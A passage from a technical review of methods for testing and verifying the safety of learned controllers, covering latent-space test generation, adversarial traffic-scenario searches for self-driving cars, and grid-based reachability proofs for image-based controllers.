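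Computing the defect requires the true states, which an engineer with only camera images doesn't have. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) use a different measure, overlap, in its place in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*. They label each recorded transition safe or unsafe by its outcome and group transitions with similar codes and actions into cells. The overlap is the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains an unsafe one. If 1,500 of 10,000 safe transitions are in such cells, the overlap is 15%. Any rule that makes one decision per cell and rejects every recorded unsafe transition must reject at least 15% of the safe ones.

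This check is also useful for test generation, because if most cells in the gap are mixed, a code there gives little information about how dangerous its state is. The result depends on cell size, since very small cells contain one transition each and never overlap, so an engineer should compare encoders using equally fine cells. When Mootz, Amani and Akhavian compared three designs on a visual navigation task, a separate encoder trained only on safety labels had less overlap than a model trained without the labels or one trained on both tasks together. This suggests using a second encoder for the certificates, but the engineer would still need the VAE to generate images and would have to link the two latent spaces.

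### Velocity and other missing information

A single image of cart-pole doesn't show the velocity of the cart or the pole, so whoever places the agent has to choose both. This choice can matter more than the code, because the same gap code can give an easy test or an impossible one. For example, if a decoded image shows the pole leaning at 8° and the pole is tipping outwards at 30° per second, steady pushing can stop it before 12° under Gymnasium's equations, but no sequence of pushes can if it is tipping at 100° per second.

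Some testers avoid the choice by fixing the starting velocity. Kang, You and colleagues did this in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) for MountainCar, a task in which a weak car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. They varied only the car's starting position to avoid invalid tests. This is simple, but it misses any failure that occurs only at other starting velocities.

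A better remedy is to give the encoder several frames, spaced far enough apart to show the motion. Gymnasium advances cart-pole by 0.02 seconds per step, so a pole tipping at 30° per second turns by only 0.6° between consecutive frames. In an image 64 pixels wide, its tip moves less than a fifth of a pixel. The encoder can also carry memory from one frame to the next, as in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025), where it combines each new observation with the previous latent state. To check whether the codes contain velocity, an engineer can train a small model to predict the recorded velocities from them. If the model does no better on new runs than guessing the average, the information is probably missing.

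More frames don't help when the camera cannot detect the danger. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) gives the example of a vehicle that must not overheat on a hot surface. In colour images, the overheating became visible only after the vehicle had left the hot area. A safety policy trained on those images learned to stay in the hot area, where the images showed no failure. With an infrared camera added, the policy drove the vehicle out before it overheated. Certificates fitted to the colour images alone would miss the same failure, and so would the tests generated from them.

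### Whether the decoded state is physically possible

A decoder can blend two states into an image that matches no possible state. Given a code between those for a pole leaning left and a pole leaning right, it may produce an image with two faint poles. An expert can discard such an image in cart-pole. Invalid states are harder to spot in Ant, a simulated four-legged robot that Prashant and Easwaran also use, because its legs have eight joints and a plausible-looking image may correspond to a pose with a foot below the floor. To check a pose, the engineer can set the simulator to it and advance one step. If bodies overlap, the simulator usually pushes them apart with a large force, causing a sudden jump in speed.

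The best measurements of invalid tests come from work on image classifiers. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, compared five test generators using 220 human assessors. An image counted as valid if a person could recognise something in it that belonged to the task, such as a digit. Two people judged each image and chose its label, which showed whether it still depicted the same thing as the original. The generator most relevant here is Sinvad, which changes latent codes at random and keeps the changes that bring the classifier closer to a mistake.

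In *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) ran a similar study with 364 assessors, using the same search method with VAEs, generative adversarial networks (GANs) and diffusion models. The table gives the results for Sinvad and for the VAEs with the larger of two step sizes. MNIST contains handwritten digits, SVHN photographed house numbers, CIFAR-10 small photos of animals and vehicles, and ImageNet larger photos of many kinds of object.

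| Study and images | Tests that fooled the classifier | Valid according to both assessors | Valid and still the original label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riccio and Tonella, MNIST | 100 | 96 | 56 |
| Riccio and Tonella, SVHN | 100 | 67 | 6 |
| Riccio and Tonella, ImageNet | 20 | 6 | 5 |
| Maryam and colleagues, MNIST | 99 | 73 | 36 |
| Maryam and colleagues, SVHN | 66 | 26 | 8 |
| Maryam and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 39 | 12 | 4 |

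Riccio and Tonella report higher validity rates for Sinvad, at 100%, 90% and 60%, because they exclude images on which the two assessors disagreed. By either count, many of the apparent failures weren't failures. On SVHN, Sinvad mostly produced convincing house numbers in which the digit had changed, so the classifier may well have been right. A better generator helps with harder images. In a study by Maryam and colleagues, the diffusion model produced 37 usable tests out of 87 on CIFAR-10, while the VAE produced 4 out of 39.

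These rates don't carry over directly to controllers. Both searches looked for images that fool a classifier, which favours ambiguous ones, whereas Algorithm 2 stays within 0.05 of recorded codes. When an expert places the agent in the simulator, the agent sees the simulator's own image instead of the decoded one, so a blurred picture does no harm if the expert can still read the right state from it. The changed labels have a closer counterpart, because a tester who places the pole where no controller could save it will record a failure that isn't the controller's fault.

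Automatic filters catch only some invalid images. The two that Riccio and Tonella tested reject an image if a VAE reconstructs it badly. The filters agreed with the human assessors 78% of the time, but both filters accepted all 20 of Sinvad's ImageNet images, including four that both assessors had rejected. A VAE trained on varied photos can rebuild almost any image from small features, even if the whole makes no sense. For the same reason, the VAE that generated a test isn't a reliable check of whether the test is valid.

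Filters can do better in a narrower setting. *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that a validator for edited driving images wrongly accepted only 3% of them, though it also discarded 18% that were valid. In *CoLT-Drive* (2026), 228 of 250 generated driving images received median scores of at least 4 out of 5 for both realism and physical plausibility. Those images had already passed a selection step, so the figure doesn't describe the generator's raw output.

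Another remedy is to pull codes towards the average code, where the generator has seen the most data. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026) tried this with a GAN in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*. Moving each code 40% of the way to the average raised the number of valid MNIST tests from 11 of 25 to 20 of 25, but made the images about a fifth less varied. On CIFAR-10 the number rose from 13 to 17, which could easily be chance in such a small sample.

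This remedy can move a border test out of the gap it was meant to check. In the two-dimensional example, the average code is $(0, 0)$, and moving the gap code $(1.5, 2.0)$ 40% of the way there gives $(0.9, 1.2)$, which is in the inner region. The engineer would get a more realistic image of a state that she already considers safe. She could instead shrink only $z_2$, which runs parallel to the borders, and use $(1.5, 1.2)$. This keeps the test in the gap, but nobody seems to have measured how much more realistic it makes the image.

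### Whether the controller can get there

Some physically possible states make tests that no controller could pass. If the cart is at 2.3 units and moving outwards at 3 units per second, no push can stop it before it reaches 2.4. Other states are survivable, but the controller being tested never enters them. An engineer needs a separate check for each case.

To check whether a test is survivable, a tester can try other controllers. For each task, Kang and colleagues select a second, independently trained policy that rarely fails in random tests, and count a failure only if this policy succeeds from the same start. Betten and colleagues use a set of policies and require at least one to pass. A pass proves that the test is possible, at least with the same random numbers. If every policy fails, the test may be impossible or merely too hard for all of them, so both methods can discard tests that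 reveal real weaknesses the policies share. Such mistakes are most likely near the border, where the tests are hardest.

None of this shows that the controller would ever reach the state by itself. If the state was recorded from the controller's own runs, the controller has already reached it. For a new state, a natural first step is to look for a similar recorded one, but the result depends on how similarity is measured. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* describes a method that swaps similar states into a run during its search. It supports the realism of these swaps partly by their high cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. If a vector contains physical quantities, doubling every number gives a vector whose similarity to the original is 1, the maximum, even though a pole at 5° is now at 10°. It is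 safer to compare the difference in each quantity with that quantity's usual range.

The engineer can also check whether the controller can reach the decoded state by running it from ordinary starts, adding small disturbances, and looking for a run that comes close. Finding one shows that the state can occur, but failing to find one may only mean that the search was too short. Even a state that can occur may not make a useful test. *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), a survey, describes generated traffic scenarios that tested nothing, although each movement was possible, because the car meant to threaten the tested vehicle hit other traffic before reaching it.

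A state that the controller reaches only after a disturbance can still make a good test, because real carts get bumped and real sensors make errors. The engineer can order such tests by the smallest disturbance needed to reach each state, starting with the smallest.

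## Searching latent spaces for failures in traffic and control

A tester who only wants to find failures can skip the barrier certificate and search the latent space directly for codes that make the controller fail. This is falsification, with a generative model supplying the candidate tests. Most of the published work concerns self-driving cars, where a code usually describes how the surrounding vehicles will move over the next few seconds. The system under test drives one car among them, called the ego vehicle. Some of these systems follow hand-written rules, so their failure rates may not carry over to reinforcement learning controllers.

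### A danger score with a penalty

Xu, Petiushko and colleagues, in *DiffScene*, write the task as a constrained problem. For a driving system $f$ and trajectories $\tau$ of the surrounding vehicles,

$$\max_{\tau}\; R(\tau, f) \quad\text{subject to}\quad C(\tau) < c.$$

Here $R$ measures the danger to the ego vehicle, $C$ measures how unnaturally the others drive, and $c$ is the most unnatural driving the tester will accept. A search over latent codes can replace this limit with a penalty:

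$$\max_{z}\; R(\mathrm{dec}(z), f) - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert z\rVert^2,$$

where $\mathrm{dec}$ is the decoder and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. Under a standard normal prior, a code's log-density falls by $\tfrac12\lVert z\rVert^2$ with its distance from 0, so rarer codes cost more.

The weight $\lambda$ determines whether the search returns a crash and how unusual that crash is. Suppose the latent space has one dimension, and a larger $z$ makes another car merge more tightly in front of the ego vehicle. The smallest gap between the cars is $8 - 4z$ metres, so they crash if $z \ge 2$. If $R$ is minus the gap, the search ends at $z = 4/\lambda$. With $\lambda = 4$, it returns a near miss with a gap of 4 metres. With $\lambda = 1$, it returns a crash at $z = 4$, but the prior produces values at least that large only about 3 times in 100,000. Only $\lambda = 2$ gives the mildest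 crash. The tester doesn't know this weight in advance and has to try several.

### Optimising the codes of a recorded scene

The direct approach starts from a recorded traffic scene and improves its latent codes by gradient steps. STRIVE, a 2022 method, does this with a traffic model built on a graph neural network, which passes information between nearby vehicles. The model's encoder turns the vehicles' movements and the map into codes. Its decoder turns codes into accelerations and turns, and a simple formula for how a car rolls and steers converts these into positions, so no vehicle can slide sideways. The search scores the decoded scene, follows the gradient back through the decoder to the codes, changes them slightly, and repeats. *Safety-Critical Traffic Simulation with Guided Latent Diffusion Model* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) reuses STRIVE's kind of autoencoder.

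An older method, AdvSim, skips the latent space and adjusts the attacking car's acceleration directly. Peng and colleagues ran STRIVE and AdvSim on nuScenes, a dataset of recorded city driving, with a rule-based planner driving the ego vehicle. STRIVE's attacker hit the ego vehicle in 22.7% of cases and AdvSim's in 24.7%. STRIVE's attacker also left the road more often (18.9% against 15.6%), and its search took longer, averaging 610 seconds against 338. In this comparison, then, the latent space made the search no more effective and the scenarios no more realistic, though Peng and colleagues were proposing a rival to both methods.

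### Guiding each denoising step

Their rival method uses a diffusion model, which generates data by removing noise in small steps. Training adds Gaussian noise to a code until almost nothing else remains, and teaches a network to predict the noise. To generate a new code, the model starts from pure noise and works backwards. Let $\alpha_k$ be the fraction of the original signal's variance that is left after $k$ noising steps, and let $\epsilon$ be the noise the network predicts in the current code $z_k$. The model first estimates the clean code, then adds back a smaller amount of noise:

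$$\hat z = \frac{z_k - \sqrt{1-\alpha_k}\,\epsilon}{\sqrt{\alpha_k}}, \qquad z_{k-1} = \sqrt{\alpha_{k-1}}\,\hat z + \sqrt{1-\alpha_{k-1}}\,\epsilon.$$

Guidance replaces $\epsilon$ with $\epsilon - s g$, where $g$ is the gradient of the danger score with respect to the code and $s$ is the guidance strength. For example, with $\alpha_k = 0.5$, $\alpha_{k-1} = 0.6$, a current code of 1.0 and predicted noise of 0.4, the estimated clean code without guidance is 1.01 and the next code is 1.04. If $s g = 0.5$, the estimate rises to 1.51 and the next code to 1.11. At each step, the network predicts the noise again from the new code, which tends to pull the code back towards ordinary traffic and so serves the same purpose as the penalty.

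Peng and colleagues decode the latent code at every denoising step to compute the gradient. Early codes are mostly noise, and the decoder was trained on clean ones, so the first gradients may be unreliable. Their score has one term that rewards attacking the ego vehicle and two that discourage other crashes and leaving the road. They run 20 denoising steps to produce several candidate scenes, then keep the one with the best score after a penalty for impossible accelerations.

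The printed formulas appear to contain two errors. Lower scores are better, and the final selection picks the lowest, but the printed guidance step moves the code towards a higher score. The attack term is also constant until the attacker comes within the collision threshold, so it can't guide a car that is further away towards a collision. The experiments probably used different formulas, because guidance did increase crashes with the ego vehicle.

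With guidance, the attacker hit the ego vehicle in 38.2% of cases and left the road in only 11.5%, and generation took 172 seconds. However, it hit other vehicles in 5.7% of cases, compared with 0.6% for AdvSim and 0.9% for STRIVE, so whether the scenes are realistic depends on the measure. The off-road figures also partly reflect the traffic models themselves, since the three models had off-road rates of about 15% to 16% with no attack.

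Xu and colleagues guide complete trajectories instead of latent codes. At each step they add $\Sigma g$ to the mean of the next trajectory, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the noise at that step. A crash is a yes-or-no event with no useful gradient, so they train a second network to predict a danger score and use its gradient as $g$. The score rises when vehicles come close, crash or prevent the ego vehicle from completing its route, and it falls when speeds are unusual. A car that parks across the road can therefore get a high score, even though no driving system could complete the route.

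They tested three reinforcement learning drivers in CARLA, a driving simulator, on three types of traffic conflict. They report that their generator produced more dangerous scenes than six other generators on three measures, and trajectories closer to ordinary driving on five. More guidance steps made the scenes more dangerous but less natural, the same trade-off that $\lambda$ controls above.

Xiao, Erden and Wang (2025), in *Controllable Latent Diffusion for Traffic Simulation*, change the diffusion model's weights by reinforcement learning instead of steering each sample. Each denoising step is an action, and the reward is given for the finished trajectory. The reward need not be differentiable, which would suit a search for crashes. But their reward is −1 for a trajectory that crashes or leaves the road, so they train the model to produce orderly traffic. The 9.8% collision rate and 9.6%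 off-road rate they report are errors in the simulated traffic, so lower is better. A tester who reversed the reward to look for crashes would need a new penalty to keep the driving plausible.

### Sampling failures in proportion to their probability

All of these searches favour the most dangerous scenes or the easiest to reach. A tester may instead want failures in the proportions in which they would occur. The distribution to sample from is then

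$$p(z \mid \text{failure}) = \frac{p(z)\,\mathbf{1}[\text{the run from } z \text{ fails}]}{\mathbb{P}(\text{failure})},$$

which is the prior restricted to the codes that fail.

In the merging example, suppose the ego vehicle also crashes if $z \le -2.5$, because it brakes too late for a car that merges slowly. Under the prior, 2.28% of codes fall in the first failure region and 0.62% in the second. About a fifth of all failures are therefore in the second region, but a search that climbs from $z = 0$ towards the first will never find them.

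Drawing from the prior and keeping the failures gives the right proportions, but takes about 34 runs per failure. Importance sampling takes fewer. The tester draws from a distribution that favours failures and weights each draw by its density under the prior divided by its density under the new distribution. If she draws from a normal distribution centred at 2, about half of the runs fail, and the weight of a code $z$ is $e^{2-2z}$. The average weight, counting safe runs as 0, estimates the failure probability, which a search for the worst case can't provide. But her new distribution almost never produces a code below −2.5, so in practice she would estimate 2.3% instead of the true 2.9%, with no sign that a second kind of failure exists.

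A guided diffusion model could in principle sample from the failure distribution, but its guidance would have to be the gradient of the log-probability that the current noisy code ends in a failure. Hand-written scores for closeness or blocked routes don't provide this gradient, so the share of each kind of crash among the scenarios a model generates with them doesn't show how common that kind would be on the road.

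### A latent space made of crashes

The autoencoders described so far learn from ordinary driving, and the search relies on a score to find dangerous scenarios. *Controllable Risk Scenario Generation from Human Crash Data for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains the VAE only on crashes. Seven numbers describe the relative position, heading and speeds of the ego vehicle and one other car, and the VAE compresses them to a five-number code. Clustering the codes into three groups recovered the three types of crash (left side, right side and front) with 99% purity, compared with 58% for the original seven numbers.

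To create a crash of type $k$, the method starts with a network that predicts normal traffic. It computes where the two cars will be at the end of the prediction, encodes that state, and measures

$$L = \tfrac12\lVert \mu - m_k\rVert^2 - w\ln p_k,$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the state's code, $m_k$ is the centre of cluster $k$, and $p_k$ is the probability of that cluster, calculated from the distances to all three centres. The method then changes the prediction network's weights to reduce $L$. It takes at most 30 small steps, so the cars' behaviour should stay near what the network learned from normal traffic.

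Lu and colleagues justify this design by noting that real accident records are scarce, but they used synthetic crashes. For one-way traffic, they paired a car that had just changed lanes with another that had been nearby at a different moment, until they had 7,000 crash states of each type. For the intersection, they ran a traffic model until vehicles collided. They have not shown that the method works with a few dozen real accidents.

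The baseline picks the most crash-prone of the futures the unmodified network predicts. In 1,000 runs of one-way traffic, aiming for a crash on the left raised the share of runs with the intended crash from 1.2% to 14.7%, and aiming for one on the right raised it from 0.7% to 11.0%. For frontal crashes, the share fell from 1.6% to 0.6%. At the intersection, the share rose for all three crash types, though the method often caused a different crash from the one intended. When the target was a frontal crash, 19.3% of runs ended in a crash, but only 3.5% ended in a frontal one.

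They measure realism by comparing the cars' final positions with those in the crash data, and the match was closer than the baseline's for most crash types. But the crash data is synthetic, and the search targets clusters taken from it. A close match is therefore better evidence that the search reaches the clusters it targets than that the generated crashes resemble real ones.

The description of the experiments mentions no separate driving system. The prediction network appears to move the ego vehicle too, and the search changes that network's weights, so it may cause each crash partly by making the ego vehicle drive worse. The rates therefore measure how often the method can create a crash in its own traffic model. To test a real controller, the search would have to keep the controller fixed and change only how the other cars behave.

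### Scenes that are solvable but still end in a crash

A crash is informative about a controller only if a better one could have avoided it. In *ScenePilot*, Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore search for scenes that are physically solvable but make the driving system fail, which they call the boundary band. This is the closest concept to the gap region between two certificates, but it compares the controller with the limits of physics, whereas both certificates describe the same controller. *ScenePilot* trains a second reinforcement learning agent to control the surrounding traffic and cause crashes, rather than using a learned latent space.

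This adversary receives two signals at every step. The first, $\phi$, is the crash risk predicted by a small network that learns from simulated runs. With a discount of 0.95 per 0.1-second step, a crash that is certain to happen in one second should score about 0.6. The closeness of the nearest car provides extra feedback during training, because crashes alone are too rare.

The second signal, $\sigma$, measures solvability. It starts from the smallest distance at which the cars could still avoid each other if both braked at once and as hard as possible. For a car following another in the same direction, this distance is usually

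$$d = \frac{v_r^2}{2a_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2a_f},$$

with speeds $v$ and braking limits $a$ for the rear and front car. Ruan and colleagues set the limit to 3 m/s² for the ego vehicle and 4 m/s² for the other car. At 15 m/s behind a car at 10 m/s, the ego vehicle needs 25 metres. A similar calculation gives the sideways distance. If $u_x$ and $u_y$ are the fractions by which the two actual distances fall short, after a credit for evasive movement, then

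$$\sigma = 1 - \sqrt{u_x^2 + u_y^2}.$$

A scene counts as solvable if $\sigma \ge 0$. Suppose the slower car merges from the next lane, moving sideways at 1 m/s, and can stop that sideways movement within 0.33 metres. If it is 5 metres ahead and 0.2 metres to the side, the shortfalls are 80% and 40%, and $\sigma$ is about 0.11, ignoring the small credit. At 2 metres ahead and 0.1 metres to the side, $\sigma$ falls to about −0.16.

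This score is a quick estimate, and it can reject solvable scenes. Suppose a car stands still 30 metres ahead of an ego vehicle travelling at 15 m/s. Braking at the assumed limit of 3 m/s² takes 37.5 metres, which is too far. But in the 2 seconds before it would reach the car, the ego vehicle can move 4 metres sideways at the assumed limit of 2 m/s², enough to pass. The formula includes swerving only if the sideways gap is already closing, so $\sigma$ is negative here. A real car on a dry road can also brake at roughly 8 m/s², although 3 may be the right limit for the simulated one. The score can also accept unsolvable scenes, because it covers one other car at a time and ignores the road edge, so the escape route it assumes may not exist.

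Training alternates between the two signals. If $\sigma$ is below a threshold now or at the next step, the adversary's update makes the scene more solvable. Otherwise it makes the scene riskier. Ruan and colleagues decide this at every step because an average over a whole run could hide a few impossible moments. They also vary the threshold between 0 and 0.35 to cover the band. For some of the scenarios they report how often runs ended in a crash during training:

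| Threshold on $\sigma$ | Runs with a crash |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 37.6% |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 25.8% |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 10.7% |
| 0.3 to 0.35 | 7.0% |
| 0.35 | 0% |

Crashes become rarer as the adversary has to leave more room, which supports testing near a border, at least when physics defines the border.

The main test used eight types of traffic conflict with ten routes each, and three reinforcement learning drivers trained with the algorithms SAC, PPO and TD3. ScenePilot's scenes ended in a crash 89% of the time, compared with 83% for ChatScene, the strongest of seven other generators, and 58% for the weakest. Ruan and colleagues trained the adversary against the SAC driver for 3,000 runs per route, kept the ten most critical runs, and replayed them with all three drivers. The SAC driver crashed in 95% of the replays and the other two in about 87%, so the scenes transfer to drivers the adversary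 wasn't trained against. These rates come from selected scenes, so they don't show how often any of the drivers would crash in ordinary traffic.

The drivers' inputs raise another doubt about solvability. Each driver receives only four numbers: the distance to the next point on its route, its speed, its turning rate, and whether a vehicle is in front. If another car runs a red light and approaches from the side, the driver may not detect it until too late. Such a crash is physically avoidable, but retraining the same controller may not prevent it, because the controller has no sensor for cars coming from the side.

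In another experiment, Ruan and colleagues generated 100 left-turn scenes against CARLA's built-in autopilot and replayed them with seven systems. More capable systems crashed less often. The autopilot crashed in 11% of the scenes, two learned planners with richer inputs in 15% and 16%, and the SAC driver in 79%. In scenes from an older generator called KING, the same four systems crashed 9%, 0%, 4% and 60% of the time, respectively.

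ScenePilot also had fewer unsolvable moments before the crash than ChatScene. The comparison used $\sigma$, which the adversary had learned to keep positive, so an independent check would be more convincing. The engineer could replay each scene with a planner given the other cars' future paths and see whether it avoids the crash.

Removing either signal made the search worse. For red-light running, the crash rate was 93% with both signals, 75% with solvability alone and 37% with risk alone. Ruan and colleagues also divided the range of the two signals into a grid and counted the cells that contained a solvable moment from a run with a crash. The share of such cells was 21% with both signals, compared with 8% and 10% with only one. The count had no minimum for predicted risk, so it included low-risk moments from these runs and may overstate how much of the band the search explored.

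### Checking a model first, then searching

*Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration* (Le, Shefin and colleagues, 2025) analyses recorded runs before searching, whereas the traffic methods start searching immediately. It tests SAC-trained controllers on two navigation tasks with obstacles or walls and on simulated insulin dosing for a diabetes patient.

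The method groups recorded states into clusters and builds a graph of how often the controller moves from one cluster to another. A learned risk estimate labels each cluster safe or unsafe. A model checker (a program that calculates exact probabilities on such graphs) then tests whether the controller's probability of reaching its goal without entering an unsafe cluster meets a required minimum. If it doesn't, the program returns a path through the graph that leads to an unsafe cluster.

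Le and colleagues treat a path to an unsafe cluster in the graph as proof that the controller is unsafe, but clustering can create paths that no run follows. If one run goes from cluster A to cluster B, and another goes from B to an unsafe cluster C, the graph contains the path A–B–C. The two runs may have passed through different parts of B, so perhaps no run from A reaches C. The engineer has to reproduce the path in the simulator before counting it as a failure.

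If the model checker finds nothing, the search begins from the recorded states with the highest estimated risk. Five encoders, each with its own latent space, embed the current state and action. If they agree, the method treats the situation as already covered by the records and changes the state in the direction that makes the controller's reward predictions less consistent. It continues until the encoders disagree or it reaches a limit. A state counts as a violation if its estimated risk is above a threshold.

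With a limit of 100 runs, Le and colleagues report more violations, and a wider variety of them, than searches guided by uncertainty alone or by risk alone. They count a violation when the estimated risk is high, not when an accident is observed, so an error in the estimator would create false violations. The changed states may also be physically impossible. Le and colleagues treat distance from the recorded data as novelty, but a large distance could be a sign that a state is impossible.

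They also guarantee that, if the whole procedure finds no violation, the probability that it missed one is at most $\delta$ under three assumptions. The first is that every unsafe run either appears in the graph or starts in a cluster already marked as high-risk. The second is that the risk estimate is accurate to within a fixed error for every state and action. The third is that the encoders recognise unfamiliar situations except with probability $\delta$.

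These assumptions contain most of the conclusion. Le and colleagues search because the graph may omit dangerous transitions, but the first assumption largely rules that out. The number of test runs also doesn't appear in the bound, so the bound gives the same $\delta$ after one run as after 100. Nor does being able to recognise an unfamiliar situation ensure that the search will visit it. By contrast, the bound for $N$ random runs gets tighter with every safe run and doesn't depend on a learned estimate being correct.

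### Comparing the searches

| Method | System tested | Failures reported | Check on realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Rule-based planner | Attacker hits it in 38% of cases | Off-road rate, other crashes, acceleration |
| Xu and colleagues | Three reinforcement learning drivers | More danger than six other generators | Distance from ordinary driving |
| Lu and colleagues | No separate system | Crashes in 8% to 20% of runs | Similarity to synthetic crashes |
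| Ruan and colleagues | Three reinforcement learning drivers, later four other systems | Crashes in 89% of selected scenes | Share of moments judged solvable |
| Le and colleagues | SAC controllers for navigation and insulin | More high-risk states than two other searches | None for the changed states |

The failure rates can't be used to rank the methods, because each has a different denominator and comes from testing a different controller. A fairer comparison would give every search the same controller and the same number of simulated runs, then count the distinct failures that a reference controller could avoid. Only ScenePilot considers whether a scenario is solvable during its search. The other methods could check this afterwards by replaying each failure with a second, reliable controller, as Kang and colleagues do.

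Coverage is harder to compare. The methods measure how far apart the generated scenes or failures are, or how many cells of a grid they fill, but nobody knows how many kinds of failure remain unfound. An engineer can estimate this by making, say, 20 versions of the controller, each with one known weakness, and running the search on all of them. If the search finds 18 of these weaknesses but none in the real controller, that is some evidence that the real controller is safe, at least against the kinds of weakness she planted. The evidence would be weak if the search had found only 6.

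Even a strong search doesn't give the probability of a violation, because it chooses each test using earlier results and ignores how often the scene occurs. The engineer still needs independent runs from ordinary random starts to estimate that probability. If 1,000 such runs are all safe, she can claim with 99.9% confidence that the controller fails in at most 0.7% of ordinary runs.

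## Learned models in place of the camera and the dynamics

Random runs and searches test a controller one scenario at a time, whereas a proof covers every scenario at once. To prove that a controller that acts on camera images is safe, an engineer first has to define which images the camera could produce. According to *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024), there is no established way to do this mathematically. The engineer can instead train a generative model to produce the images, then prove that the controller is safe for every image the model can generate. The proof applies to the model's images, so its practical value depends on how well they match the camera's.

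### Joining a generator to the controller

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) applied this idea to an aircraft taxiing along a runway in a flight simulator. The controller receives a grey image of 8 by 16 pixels from a camera on the wing. A neural network uses the image to estimate the aircraft's distance $p$ from the centre line, in metres, and its heading error $\theta$, in degrees. The steering angle is $\phi = -0.74p - 0.44\theta$.

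The controller's camera image has only 128 pixels, but splitting each pixel's range in two would still give $2^{128}$ cells to check. Katz and colleagues therefore trained a generator $g(s, z)$ that turns the aircraft's state $s = (p, \theta)$ and a two-number latent code $z$ into an image. The state determines the camera's view of the runway, and the code accounts for other variation, such as whether a dash of the centre line is visible. Feeding the generator's output into the controller gives a combined network with 4 inputs instead of 128.

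The generator is a conditional GAN, trained against a second network that learns to distinguish generated images from real ones for the same state. The training data were 10,000 images from a 200-metre stretch of one runway. Most verification tools can analyse only simple networks, so Katz and colleagues trained a smaller network to imitate the generator and verified that one.

This kind of generator would also help with test scenarios because it starts from a physical state. With Prashant and Easwaran's decoder, the tester would have to infer the state from an image.

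### Checking every cell

The proof works as follows:

1. Divide the positions from −11 to 11 metres and the headings from −30° to 30° into a grid of 128 by 128 cells, or 16,384 in total.
2. For each cell, use a verification tool to find the lowest and highest steering angles over all states in the cell and all codes.
3. Use the equations of motion to calculate the range of possible next states, and list every cell that this range touches.
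4. Mark the cells off the runway. Then mark every cell that can lead to a marked one, and repeat until nothing changes. The aircraft is safe from any cell that remains unmarked.

Suppose a cell covers positions about 2 metres from the centre line and headings from 0° to 0.47°. If the network's position estimates for this cell range from 1.5 to 2.6 metres and its heading estimate is 0°, the steering angle is between −1.92° and −1.11°. At 5 m/s, with 5 metres between the front and back wheels, one second of steering changes the heading by about the steering angle. The new heading is between −1.92° and −0.64°, which overlaps four heading cells, so the proof has to account for all four.

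Katz and colleagues proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any position on it if the heading error is reasonably small. The inconclusive cells on the runway are near its edges and have the aircraft pointing outwards, probably with too little time to turn. If the heading error starts below 10°, the aircraft reaches a small region near the centre line within 16 seconds and stays there. Katz and colleagues map the verified cells but don't state what share of the grid these cover or how long the computation took.

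Training used codes between −1 and 1, but the proof covers only those between −0.8 and 0.8, because codes near the edge often produced visibly flawed images. Removing them was reasonable, but a weakness of the approach is that a generator with less variety makes the controller easier to verify. One of the generators that Katz and colleagues tried seemed to produce only views from between the dashes of the centre line. It might well have allowed them to verify more cells, but only by leaving out images that the real camera would take.

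To detect this, for each training image they find the closest image the generator can produce and measure the distance between the two. The generator they chose produced closer matches than the one that left out the dashes. This measure helps compare generators, but the proof doesn't use it. A camera image that differs slightly from every generated one could still lead to a different steering angle.

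### When the proof is too coarse

Many of the inconclusive cells may be safe. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) identifies two reasons the original method can fail to prove a safe cell safe. The original method combines the range of states in a cell with the range of steering angles as if any angle could occur in any state. It also rounds the result up to whole cells after every step, and these errors accumulate.

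They address the first problem by including the equations of motion in the network analysis, which keeps each state linked to its own steering angle. For the second, they chain several control steps into one large network and round only at the end. Starting from a single aircraft cell, the original method marks 55 cells as reachable after two steps, while theirs marks 25. The region where the aircraft finally settles shrinks from 661 cells to 240.

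The difference is larger in the second example, a car that must brake for a stopped vehicle. The grid has 10,000 cells, each 0.6 metres of distance by 0.3 m/s of speed, and the controller acts every 0.05 seconds. In that time, a car in the slowest row of cells moves at most 0.015 metres. This is enough to touch the next cell, so the one-step method treats that whole cell as reachable. After enough repetitions, a car 60 metres away that is barely moving appears able to hit the stopped vehicle.

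Cai and colleagues tested two controllers, one with a convolutional network and one with a transformer:

| Control steps analysed together | Cells proved safe, convolutional | Cells proved safe, transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 390 |
| 2 | 384 | 2,890 |
| 3 | 2,669 | 5,707 |

For the convolutional controller, simulations found failures in 3,463 cells. Another 3,868 remain inconclusive, where 5,000 simulated runs from each cell found no failure. Most of these are probably inconclusive because the proof is too coarse, so they would make poor test scenarios, although they resemble the gap region between two certificates. Analysing more than three steps together took too much computing time to be practical.

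Slowing the controller from 20 decisions per second to 5 reduced the inconclusive share from 38.7% to 3.5%, because the car moves further between roundings. It also increased the number of cells with known failures by 4.4%. The slower controller is slightly worse, but an engineer would know much more about where it is safe.

The braking proof covers only a narrow range of latent values, with each of the four numbers between −0.01 and 0.01, and it is unclear how much the resulting images vary. Cai and colleagues state that safety with generated images doesn't guarantee safety in the real world.

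### Sampled starts and worst-case images

Checking a whole grid becomes impractical as the number of state variables grows. Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, sample $N$ starting states and verify each one separately. From each start, a verification tool computes the set of states that the system could reach in $K$ steps under any latent code. If this set contains no unsafe state, the start counts as verified. With $M$ verified starts, they conclude with confidence $1-\delta$ that

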